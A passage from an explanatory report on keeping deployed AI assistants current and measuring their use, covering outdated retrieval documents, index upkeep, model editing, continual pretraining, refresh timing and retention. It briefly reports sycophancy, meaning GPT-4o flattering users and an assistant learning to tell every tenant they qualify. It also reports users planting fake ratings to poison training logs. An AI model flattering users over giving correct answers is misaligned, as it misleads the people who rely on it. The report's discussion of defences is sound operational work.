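In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote 96,124 questions about them. In one experiment, they gave three models a current passage and two irrelevant ones, then added an outdated passage. They also gave the models the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

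| Model | Correct without the outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong or misleading without it | Wrong or misleading with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model responded with some form of "I don't know." Models also tended to do this when the search found neither a current nor an outdated passage, but they often gave a confident wrong answer when it found only an outdated one. A benefits assistant is therefore safer with a page missing than with an outdated version of it.

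No single passage order works best for every model. The large Llama model answered 88.0% of questions correctly with the newest passage first, compared with 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, scoring 61.7%, compared with 40.8% with the newest first.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones are vulnerable too. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official sources had reversed their position on a question of medicine, law, software or platform policy. For questions that a model answered correctly from memory, they tested whether one outdated document changed the answer. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

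The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt only included an outdated document, the document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The samples were small, at just over 50 questions each, but the increase is too large to be chance. Operators have a good reason to give this instruction, because the documents may be newer than the model's training data, but they then rely on somebody to keep the documents correct.

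### Why search does not remove old versions by itself

Search software ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and an old version of a passage usually matches as well as the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose deadline changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well.

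An outdated document sometimes matches a search query better than the newer document that overrides it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a search on whether a drug's approval is still valid. The search finds the approval but misses the later recall notice because the notice uses different vocabulary. An operator can avoid this by putting the notice at the top of the original page as well as publishing it separately.

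Favouring recent pages helps exclude outdated documents, but it can also exclude current ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. After they gave newer documents more weight, the outdated share fell to 50%, but the current share also fell, to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues reduced overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points with a method that combined relevance and date. The benefit almost vanished when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could make the results worse.

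Deleting superseded content reduces outdated answers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested questions about code and settings that had changed. When the model had to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the old value for 15–40% of questions. A system that first removed old values from the store, using a fixed rule for which value replaces which, gave the old value for 0–3%. Versions that guessed from similarity still gave it 25–60% of the time, so operators shouldn't rely on software to infer which of two similar pages is obsolete.

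Some products need to keep old versions of their documents, because a programmer may be using last year's release of a library or a tenant may be disputing last year's rent. *VersionRAG* (2025) keeps the old versions and records how each one follows from the one before and what changed. It answered 94.4% of questions about versioned documents correctly, and on software documents it beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 points.

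### Owners, expiry dates and re-indexing

Someone who knows the subject has to decide when a page is out of date. In the invented housing-benefit assistant, each page could have a named owner in the housing department, a review date and, where the rule has a known end, an expiry date. The city's software would send the owner a reminder after a missed review. When a page expired, the software would remove it from the index and the assistant would refer tenants to a caseworker.

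The expiry date should also appear in the text that the model reads. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and told them that the current date was either before or after the advice changed. The dates alone made little difference to the answers, just as date labels had barely helped in the Vietnamese tests. When the text stated when the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-weight Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-weight Llama model did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. A statement such as "This cap applies until June 30, 2026" is therefore much more useful than "Published July 1, 2025".

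After a member of staff edits a page, the index needs the same change:

1. Delete every passage that came from the old page, using the page's identifier. A search for similar text could miss some.
2. Split the new page into passages, convert them to numbers and add them.
3. Delete any saved answers that relied on the old page.
4. Ask a few test questions, and check that the new figure appears and the old one doesn't.

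The index should include only published pages. Many publishing systems keep every version of a page, and *ContextNest* (2026) warns that an index of everything in storage may return old versions alongside the current one. Comparing the index with the website every night would catch pages that staff deleted from one but not the other. The city has to rebuild the whole index only when it changes the embedding model or the way it splits pages.

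### Prompts and fine-tuning

Like a page, a prompt can go out of date if staff have written facts into it, such as a phone number or this year's income limit. It makes sense to move such facts into documents that have owners, and keep the prompt for instructions on how to answer. Editing those instructions takes little work, though testing the result may take more.

Fine-tuning suits tasks where examples are clearer than instructions, such as sorting messages into the city's own categories or recognising new attacks. It is a poor way to keep up with changing facts, because each change needs new examples and another round of training.

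A form of fine-tuning called LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, LoRA trains two smaller grids, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. If r is 128, it trains about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The operator can undo the update by removing the addition.

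Narrow training can still weaken a model's other abilities. Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, a survey, measure this forgetting as

forgetting = average over earlier tasks of (best score reached − score now)

If a model's score falls from 90 to 84 on one earlier task and from 80 to 78 on another, its forgetting is the average drop, 4 points. An operator can calculate this only if it keeps test questions for the old tasks and reruns them after training the model on a new task.

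### Why editing single facts has scaled poorly

Fact editing aims to change a single fact in a model without retraining it. The usual methods find the layers that seem to store the fact, such as who a city's mayor is, and adjust the weights in those layers until the model gives the new name.

A single edit can work well, but a product needs many in succession. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models first slowly lost earlier edits and the ability to do other tasks, then suddenly became practically useless. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, trace the damage to two causes. The methods train too hard on each edited fact, and the numbers in the edited layers keep growing, which gives those layers too much influence over the model's output. They made 10,000 edits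 without loss on other tasks by stopping each edit earlier and limiting this growth.

Edits have to work in ordinary use as well as preserve the model's other abilities. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) made edits one after another and tested them under realistic conditions. The best method produced the new fact 40.5% of the time, and the others averaged 9.3%. *HiEdit* (2026) tested 8,000 successive edits and reports that, on one dataset, the rival methods that best protected unrelated facts did so largely by failing to learn the new ones. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the overall score of a method designed for short sequences of edits fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40 on Llama 3.1 8B.

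*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) makes some progress by teaching a model new facts through stories and practice questions that require reasoning from them. Earlier edits faded only modestly over five batches, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test did not decline. But this method is closer to a small training run than to a quick correction.

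In *UniEdit* (2025), methods that look up stored corrections when a question arrives withstood repeated edits best. An operator with a retrieval index can do much the same by correcting a page. A document can also include the consequences of a change, as Vietnam's conversion tables do for its merged provinces and wards.

### How continual pretraining works

Continual pretraining means training an existing model further on newer general text. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. The model may learn the new text poorly or forget what it learned from the old text, but the standard recipe deals with both problems.

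The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training so the weights stabilise. If they then train the model on new text at that low rate, it hardly adapts, so they raise the rate again and gradually lower it. The larger steps overwrite some older knowledge. To limit this, developers mix some of the old text in with the new, a method called replay.

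Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* that the combination works at a substantial scale. They trained a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from one collection of English text, then on 300 billion from another. The table shows the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

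| Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Then new text, without replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Then new text with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| From scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Without replay, the model got worse on the old text by as much as it improved on the new. Replacing 5% of the new text with old text prevented most of that decline and brought the average loss within 0.02 of full retraining, a difference of about 2% in perplexity. The update used half as much training as starting again. A bigger change needed more replay: a smaller model moving from English to German needed 25% old text to match full retraining on average.

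Ibrahim and colleagues updated each model once, and the new text differed from the old text more in source or language than in date. A provider that wants to keep a model current has to update it repeatedly for years.

### Ten years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated regular model updates using 114 archives of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the first archive, then updated them on each later one in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, at intervals of about two years in the archives.

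The most successful version drew half of each update's text from the current archive and half from all earlier ones, and it lowered the peak learning rate with each update. The scores below show how much higher the loss was than that of a model trained on all text up to July 2024, so lower is again better. NumPy and PyTorch are software libraries whose manuals change with each release.

| Method | Tokens used | Older web text | Current web text | Current NumPy manual | Current PyTorch manual |
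|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.070 | −0.002 |
| Updates with half replay and a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| New model every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.057 |

On general web text, the updated model matched the retrained models on older text and beat them on current text, using 2.6 times less computation. However, by the end it had trained on twice as much text as the newest retrained model. When Li and colleagues gave it the same amount, its score on older text was 0.025, compared with −0.003. The retrained models also scored slightly higher on 22 general tasks, at 50.6% against 49.3%.

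Replay helped with NumPy, which dates from 1995, but hurt with PyTorch, which came out in 2016, after many of the replayed pages. Old text can preserve knowledge that is still correct, but it also reinforces outdated facts. Fernandez and colleagues found a similar conflict in a small model updated on a year of Wikipedia edits. Mixing in old articles lowered the model's perplexity on new names and events from 41.4 to 37.3, but raised its perplexity on changed facts from 63.0 to 67.6. Without the old articles, its perplexity on changed facts improved to 56.7, but its perplexity on new names and events got worse.

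The right learning rate also depends on the size of the update. Ibrahim and colleagues raised it back to its original peak for one very large update. Li and colleagues got their best results on monthly updates with a peak about 30 times lower than in initial training.

### What the 2026 results add

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on events after the cutoff rose by 0.043 on average, and five of the six models improved. Each model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original average.

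They added no old text deliberately, but only 30–40% of the pages had web addresses absent from earlier archives. The rest were new copies of pages already archived, some of them unchanged, so the data included replay anyway. A provider that removed every previously archived page might find that its model forgets more.

The averages hide many changed answers, like the negative flips described earlier. Across 191 comparisons of models and settings,

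share of answers newly wrong = 0.60 × share newly right + 2.5 percentage points

An update that corrects 10% of answers typically spoils about 8.5%, and one that corrects 20% spoils about 14.5%. Every setting that taught a model a lot also made it forget a good deal.

Some of the improvement may not come from new knowledge. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most, improved by 12.2 points on true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff but by 16.7 points on those about earlier events, so it may have become better at answering true-or-false questions. The multiple-choice results are more convincing evidence of new knowledge, with gains of 5.8 points on later events and 2.0 on earlier ones.

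Öncel and colleagues' findings are encouraging for an operator that runs its own open model. They did each training run on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Training on 6 billion selected tokens worked nearly as well as training on a broader set of 40 billion, and most of the benefit came in the first third of training. LoRA did as well as full training when its rank, r, was at least 128. It used less memory but took as long. The models kept the new knowledge through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although one common method of tuning a model to people's preferences slightly reduced the gain in one of two models. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the raw model and then repeating the assistant training, so an operator needs both the raw model and the data for the assistant training.

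The order of the training text may also matter. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) tested a short extra stage of training that kept each person's recent records in date order. Gemma 2 9B then gave the current fact for 98% of questions that mentioned no date, up from 42%. A model that had seen the same records shuffled needed 1.8 times as many steps to learn later changes as the ordered one. The records were structured, so the result may not carry over to ordinary web pages.

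### The hazards of training on a product's own traffic

As training data, an operator's conversation logs are a more reliable guide to what its users ask than to what the product should answer.

Users can reward pleasing answers over correct ones, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery. A tenant may give a thumbs-up to "You qualify" and a thumbs-down when correctly told they don't. If the city trains on those ratings, the assistant may learn to tell everyone they qualify. Caseworkers' grades are slower to collect but measure what the city cares about.

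Another risk is that the model's own answers return as training data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which each round of training used only synthetic data (data produced by a model). Quality collapsed over successive rounds in language models and other kinds of model. Rare cases are the easiest to lose. Suppose that one question in 1,000 concerns tenants in houseboats and that each round trains on 1,000 generated examples. The first round has a 37% chance of containing no houseboat questions, and if it contains none, later rounds can't recover them because they train only on generated data.

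Real products rarely discard all their original data, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persisted with mixed data and a separate argument that accumulating data only delays it. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "model collapse" for at least four different problems. The safest finding for operators to rely on, from work cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), is that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. For the city, new real data means answers that caseworkers wrote or checked. The safety filter that retrained on its own labels is a partial exception, but it did well only after human labels had given it a good start.

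Conversations also contain private information. A model can memorise unusual passages and repeat them to someone else, and deleting a conversation from the database doesn't remove it from the weights. Replay makes privacy harder to protect because the operator has to keep old data that it may have promised to delete. Zheng and colleagues describe using a model to generate imitations of the old data instead, but that again means training on synthetic text.

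Finally, anyone who can use a public chatbot can plant data in its logs. The coding assistant's users rated so few replies that fifty fake ratings would have made up a fifth of the total. Operators can limit how much any one account contributes and have staff check unusual clusters before training. They should also keep the test set separate from user data, so that an attacker can't corrupt both the training data and the test set.

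### How long should a refresh interval be?

Refreshing too often wastes money, and refreshing too rarely lets errors build up. If each refresh costs C, and the daily loss from outdated answers starts at zero and grows by a each day, then a refresh every T days has an average daily cost of

average cost = C/T + aT/2

The first term spreads the cost of the refresh over the interval. The second is the average loss, since the daily loss climbs steadily from 0 to aT. Setting the slope to zero, −C/T² + a/2 = 0, gives the cheapest interval:

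T = √(2C/a)

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, and each wrong answer costs $10. There is then one more wrong answer each day than the day before, so a is $10 per day squared. If a refresh costs $8,000, T is √1,600, or 40 days.

| Interval | Refresh cost per day | Average loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $400 | $100 | $500 |
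| 40 days | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 80 days | $100 | $400 | $500 |

An interval that is half or twice the ideal adds only 25% to the cost, so rough estimates of C and a are good enough. Because of the square root, a refresh that costs four times as much should happen half as often. At the same rate of loss, a page correction that costs $80 would be worth making every four days, so documents and models need separate timetables.

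The refresh cost, C, should include testing and the expected harm from a bad update. If one refresh in ten causes $20,000 of damage, that adds $2,000 to the average cost and lengthens the interval to about 45 days. The formula assumes that a refresh removes the whole loss, which continual pretraining doesn't do.

### Schedules and triggers

The formula doesn't work when the loss comes all at once. If the city changes its rent cap and a tenth of questions concern it, 92 answers a day that used to be right become wrong, costing $920 a day. On a 40-day schedule, a change on a random date would go uncorrected for 20 days on average and cost $18,400. Correcting the page the same day would take a few hours of staff time. Governments usually announce rules in advance, so the owner can prepare the new page early and publish it when the rule takes effect.

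When changes are gradual, an operator can choose between retraining on fixed dates and retraining whenever a monitor detects a change. In a simulation of a drifting model, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) found that retraining when errors rose gave clearly better accuracy than retraining at fixed intervals, for the same number of retrainings. But the operator must know the error rate to do this. A monitor that only detects drift can trigger retraining that brings little benefit. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a property firm whose model predicts prices. If prices have changed for studio flats but customers ask about mansions, a new model is hardly worth its cost.

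Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared several retraining policies on seven datasets. Their own method uses how earlier models' error changed over time to forecast the error with and without retraining, and retrains only if the forecast reduction in error exceeds the cost of retraining. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. The total cost is the error rate summed over the test periods, plus 0.9 for each retraining when retraining is expensive or 0.1 when it is cheap.

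| Policy | Retrainings when expensive | Total cost when expensive | Retrainings when cheap | Total cost when cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when a detector finds drift | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Retrain when the forecast favours it | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible with hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift detector retrained equally often in both cases because it does not factor in cost. Even so, across a range of costs, it outperformed the fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets. Another detector did worse than the schedule on five, so the value of triggered retraining depends on which detector is used. Forecasting performed best on six datasets and slightly worse than an older cost-based method on flight delays.

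Regol and colleagues studied classifiers of prices, reviews and animal photographs, for which correct labels eventually arrive. They also had results from about seven earlier periods to learn from. A new language-model product has neither, so its operator would do better to combine known events with a schedule that catches what the triggers miss. For the housing-benefit assistant, the timetable might look like this:

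| Part | Refresh when | At the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on benefit rules | A rule changes or a caseworker reports an error | Owner's review every three months |
| Other pages | The source changes | Owner's review once a year |
| Retrieval index | Staff edit a page | Nightly comparison with the website |
| Prompt | Tests confirm a fault or the model changes | Review every six months |
| Model | A newer one does clearly better on the city's tests | Well before the retirement date |

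## Why do people stop using an assistant, and how is low use measured?

An assistant that hardly anyone uses brings little benefit, however carefully staff maintain it. Its faults also stay hidden for longer. If a fault spoils one conversation in 200, about 45 people will run into it in a month with 9,000 conversations. In a month with 300, there is a 22% chance that nobody will, and anyone who does will probably not report it. Low use can be a symptom of bad answers, but it also has other causes, and retraining the model fixes few of those.

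### What containment leaves out

Suppose that 100,000 people visit the city's housing-benefit pages in a month and that the invented assistant appears on every page.

| Step | Number | Share of visitors |
|---|---|---|
| People visit the pages | 100,000 | 100% |
| They ask the assistant a question | 9,000 | 9% |
| The conversation ends without a member of staff | 5,400 | 5.4% |
| The assistant solves the problem | 3,600 | 3.6% |

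Containment is the share of conversations that end without a member of staff taking over, whether or not the assistant solved the problem. Here it is 5,400 out of 9,000, or 60%. The resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the problem, is 40%. The assistant's reach among all visitors is much smaller:

reach = share of visitors who ask × resolution rate = 9% × 40% = 3.6%

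A third of the contained conversations, 1,800 in all, ended with the problem unsolved. Some of those tenants gave up, and others may have believed a wrong answer. Another 91,000 visitors never asked anything. A team that watched only containment would miss both groups and conclude that the assistant handles most of its work.

Containment mirrors the hand-over rate and is just as ambiguous. If 900 more tenants give up before reaching a caseworker, containment rises to 70%, although the assistant solves no more problems than before. Containment can also fall when the service gets better. Suppose the city puts a rent-cap calculator on its front page, and 2,000 tenants use it for easy questions that the assistant used to answer correctly. The assistant is left with 7,000 harder conversations, and containment drops to 49%, although no tenant is worse off.

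Reach also has a weakness, because many visitors only want to download a form and don't need the assistant. If a short survey showed that 30,000 of all visitors had a question, the assistant would be solving problems for 12% of the people who might need it.

Resolution is the hardest of these figures to measure, because a conversation log may not show whether the user's problem was solved. *MonitrLLM* (2026) compared transcripts with users' own reports of the outcome. In one case, the conversation looked productive and the user rated it positively, but their note on the outcome showed that it had failed. Users sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones, so a long conversation may be a sign of difficulty rather than interest. The city could ask a sample of tenants a week later whether their problem was solved, or check how many of them phoned the housing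 office about the same problem.

### Who comes back, and after how long

Retention is the share of people who start using a product in one month and use it again in a given later month. An operator should calculate it separately for each starting month, because later users often differ from early ones, as Hicke and Tomlinson found with Bing Copilot. Suppose that 60% of a product's 100 volunteer testers return each month, and that a public launch then brings in 1,000 people, of whom 30% return. Combined retention would be 33%, almost half the earlier figure, even though the volunteers still return at the same rate.

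Scout, an assistant used in Duke University's hospitals, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites its sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.8% of users were active one month after the month they started, 47.5% after three months and 45.9% after six. Use appears to drop early and then level off, but the one-month figure covers 753 people and the six-month figure only 342, all early joiners, many of whom had worked with the institute that built Scout. Retention could be quite different among the 1,722 people who started in July 2026, when Scout opened to clinicians across the health system. They had joined too recently to be counted in any of these figures.

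Total activity is a poor measure of retention. From one week in June to another, the number of tasks users gave Scout rose by 55%, but the number of active users rose by only 9%. The heaviest fifth of users, measured by tasks per active day, accounted for 59% of all tasks, but 12% of these users used Scout on only one day.

Some products have low retention because people seldom need them. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes an assistant that helps managers rehearse difficult conversations with their staff. More than 40,000 managers used it in six months, and 22% came back. In the two weeks before annual reviews were due, use was four times its average. A manager who prepares for one review a year has little reason to return between reviews, so retention after one month would be a poor measure of quality. A tenant who claims housing benefit once also has little reason to return, and if that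 tenant does come back the next day, the first answer may not have worked.

People who leave may also come back. *State of AI* (2026) tracks users of individual models on OpenRouter. Most groups of users shrank quickly, and the best kept about 40% of their users after five months. In several groups of DeepSeek users, however, retention fell and then rose again. These figures are for models rather than finished products, so someone who drops one model may still use the same application with another.

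### What logs show about workplace assistants

The best evidence on a workplace assistant comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 7,137 workers in 66 large firms. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meeting and document software. About 90% of those given it tried it, and 55% used it at least once a week in the first weeks. Weekly use had settled at around 37% by the last two months of the six-month trial.

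The differences between firms were much larger than the decline over time. The average worker used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm people worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, and their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Industry explained less than a fifth as much as the firm. Everyone had the same product, so its quality alone can't explain the differences. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may, but they could not observe either. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024, and today's assistants are far more capable, so the contrast between firms is probably a better guide than the 37%.

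Colleagues seem to matter more for whether people try a tool than for whether they keep using it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who could use Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a text terminal. Engineers counted as retained if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager already used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none did, and the odds of staying were 66% higher. The researchers, who work for the company that sells the tool, could not tell whether people copied their colleagues or whether similar people work together.

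Engineers who already used another version of Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new tool, but their odds of staying were 12–15% lower. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar alternative. Low retention in such a group may mean that the older tool is good enough. Employers can also end use by withdrawing access. Shortly after the study, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences, so use there would have fallen regardless of what they thought of the tool.

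Access and promotion clearly matter too, though few studies separate their effects. An average of 2.9 people a day used Scout for the first time before its system-wide launch, compared with 61 a day in the 29 days afterwards. The launch combined wider access, a place inside the hospitals' record system, and publicity, so the rise can't be credited to any one of them. By August 6, about a third of the 8,306 eligible clinicians had completed the required course of around 11 minutes, and 78% of those who completed it had used Scout. Most of the clinicians who had not used Scout had therefore not completed the course. They may have disliked the course, not known about it or had no interest in Scout.

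Figures for public-facing assistants are more limited. Atlanta runs a chatbot for non-emergency requests such as broken traffic lights. According to *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), people reported 836 cases a month through it in 2023 and 1,069 in 2024, an increase of 28%. These counts show growing use of a new service, but they don't measure how many people returned or had their problem solved.

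*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) argues that company dashboards can show that use is low but not what kind of problem this is. It cites figures from ActivTrak, a company that sells workplace monitoring, in which 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next but only 2% had made it a consistent part of their work. A product can therefore keep most of its users and still make little difference to their work.

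### ExpertBot: diagnosing an unpopular chatbot

ExpertBot was a chatbot in Microsoft Teams that helped staff at an IT organisation find colleagues with particular skills. It searched skill databases, documents and internal forums. Two interviews at the start of a research project showed that the chatbot's quality was poor and few people used it. The organisation had no criteria for judging it and no procedure for improving it.

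The researchers looked for criteria in earlier work. They narrowed 1,895 articles to 67, extracted 221 criteria, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and revised the list after interviews with seven experts. The final set has 33 detailed criteria under six headings:

| Heading | Example of what to check |
|---|---|
| Input | Do users have to enter the same information twice? |
| Output | Is the knowledge base up to date, and are answers a manageable length? |
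| Human-like features | Can the chatbot handle small talk? |
| Control of the dialogue | Does it recover from a misunderstanding or hand over to a person? |
| Performance | How often does it complete the task, and how quickly? |
| Data privacy | Does it store as little personal data as possible? |

Interviewees said that many users test a chatbot with small talk first and quickly lose interest if it fails.

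The team then used the criteria in three phases. It first looked for weak areas and found six problems with ExpertBot's output and performance, including answers with the wrong level of detail, poorly justified recommendations and slow task completion. It then interviewed seven people about possible improvements, built mock-ups of the current chatbot and a changed version, and asked six people which worked better and why. Finally, the organisation added the changes they favoured to the live chatbot and told users about them. The procedure is meant to start again whenever data show a new problem or a regular review is due.

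The project showed that a team could use the criteria to find problems and choose between designs. It did not show that more people used ExpertBot afterwards or that its answers became more accurate. The second round of evaluation, which might have tested this, was not part of the project. A handful of people saw both versions of the mock-ups and gave their opinions. The team called this an A/B test, though that term usually means giving different versions to different users and measuring what they do. ExpertBot was an older kind of chatbot that sorted messages into predefined intents. Lewandowski (2024), whose dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* presents the criteria and the procedure, acknowledges that more studies over longer periods may be needed.

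The criteria mostly concern the chatbot itself, but people who run chatbots say the organisation around it matters too. At six organisations in Norway that had introduced customer-service chatbots, 14 owners, managers, developers and customer-service staff described what success depended on. Their answers covered five areas: how the team was organised, how the organisation managed the change, the skills it had or could acquire, the resources it provided, and how it measured performance. They often judged success by the share of issues resolved, customer satisfaction, users' feedback and the fall in requests to staff. The interviews took place before chatbots built on large language models became common, and they recorded practitioners' beliefs without measuring how much hiring or training increased use. Still, the emphasis on the organisation fits the wide differences between firms in the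 Copilot trial.

### Does one error drive people away?

Users seem most likely to abandon an assistant when they meet an error on their first attempt. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, an assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. First-time users who met an error had a 10% chance of returning, compared with 53% for those whose first attempt succeeded. The researchers call these errors catastrophic, apparently meaning that the service failed rather than that it gave a subtly wrong answer. Slowness mattered less. For full reports, the share of users who left stayed close to 11% for waits under five minutes.

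People who have benefited from an assistant are more forgiving of its errors. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner was relying on a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation when it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways. A medical student who received a false figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." But the study recruited only daily users, so it excluded anyone who had quit after an error.

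A simple model shows how both findings could be true. Suppose that people estimate an assistant's reliability as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

which amounts to starting with an open mind and learning from experience. A newcomer whose only attempt failed would estimate 1/3, or 33%. Someone with 20 successes and one failure would estimate 21/23, or 91%. The same error leaves the newcomer with a poor opinion and the regular user with a good one.

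*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors affect demand in a controlled experiment. Each of 577 US adults saw a tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

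If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they saw, its value would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25, but the average bid fell by only $0.06. They may have thought their own instructions would work better. The experiment also can't show the effect of a first error, because every participant saw at least one, and nobody had a real problem at stake.

Steady use is weak evidence that an assistant's answers are right, because people can lose trust only over errors they notice. In April 2026, clinicians testing a way to write discharge summaries with Scout found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of medicine doses and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians record doses could spot the mistake.

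### Which causes can retraining fix?

| Cause of low use | Typical sign | Main remedy | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | People try it, get poor answers and leave | Correct the document, search, prompt or model at fault | Yes, if the model is at fault |
| Poor fit with the work | Answers are good but suit few of people's tasks | Change what the product does or where it appears | Rarely |
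| No announcement or difficult access | Few people ever try it | Publicise it and simplify access | No |
| Distrust after an error | People stay away after the fault is fixed | Tell them what has changed | Only by preventing further errors |
| A better alternative | People do the same task with another tool | Offer something the other tool lacks, or withdraw the product | Only if they left because of its answers |

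Poor fit often affects only some tasks. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compared what staff in a Copilot pilot at a US state transport department expected to use the tool for with what they later reported. Among people whose acceptance of Copilot held steady or improved, use for emails and other communication was close to what they had expected, but the share using it for presentations was 28 percentage points lower than expected. They seem to have kept using the tool for work it suited. People whose acceptance declined reported less use than expected for most tasks. These are survey answers, so they may not match actual use.

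Some people leave without discovering what a product can do. In a study of chat logs, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people who phrased their requests in more varied ways during their first sessions kept using the tool longer. The paper attributes this to early exploration, but curious people may be more likely both to experiment and to stay. If exploration does help, showing a few example questions on the opening screen would be a cheaper way to keep users than introducing a new model.

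An operator can easily miss users switching to a competing tool because it usually sees only its own logs. Dillon and colleagues' data covered only Copilot, so a worker who switched to ChatGPT would have looked like someone who had stopped using AI. To distinguish the two, an operator has to ask former users what they use now.

The funnel helps narrow down the cause. In the city's case, the assistant's answers can't have put off the 91,000 visitors who never asked a question, unless they heard about those answers from other tenants. Even if retraining made the assistant solve every problem, its reach would rise only from 3.6% to 9% unless more people asked. Doubling the share who ask would raise it to 7.2% without improving the answers, if the new users' questions were no harder.

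The city could test whether awareness is the problem by mentioning the assistant in its letters to a random half of claimants. If many more people in that half used it than in the other, it would be worth extending the publicity. But an assistant that solves only 40% of problems would give most newcomers a bad first experience and, judging by the Asta figures, some of them would not return. It therefore makes sense to fix the most common wrong answers before sending the letters.

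## What does the evidence say about deployments that are neglected?

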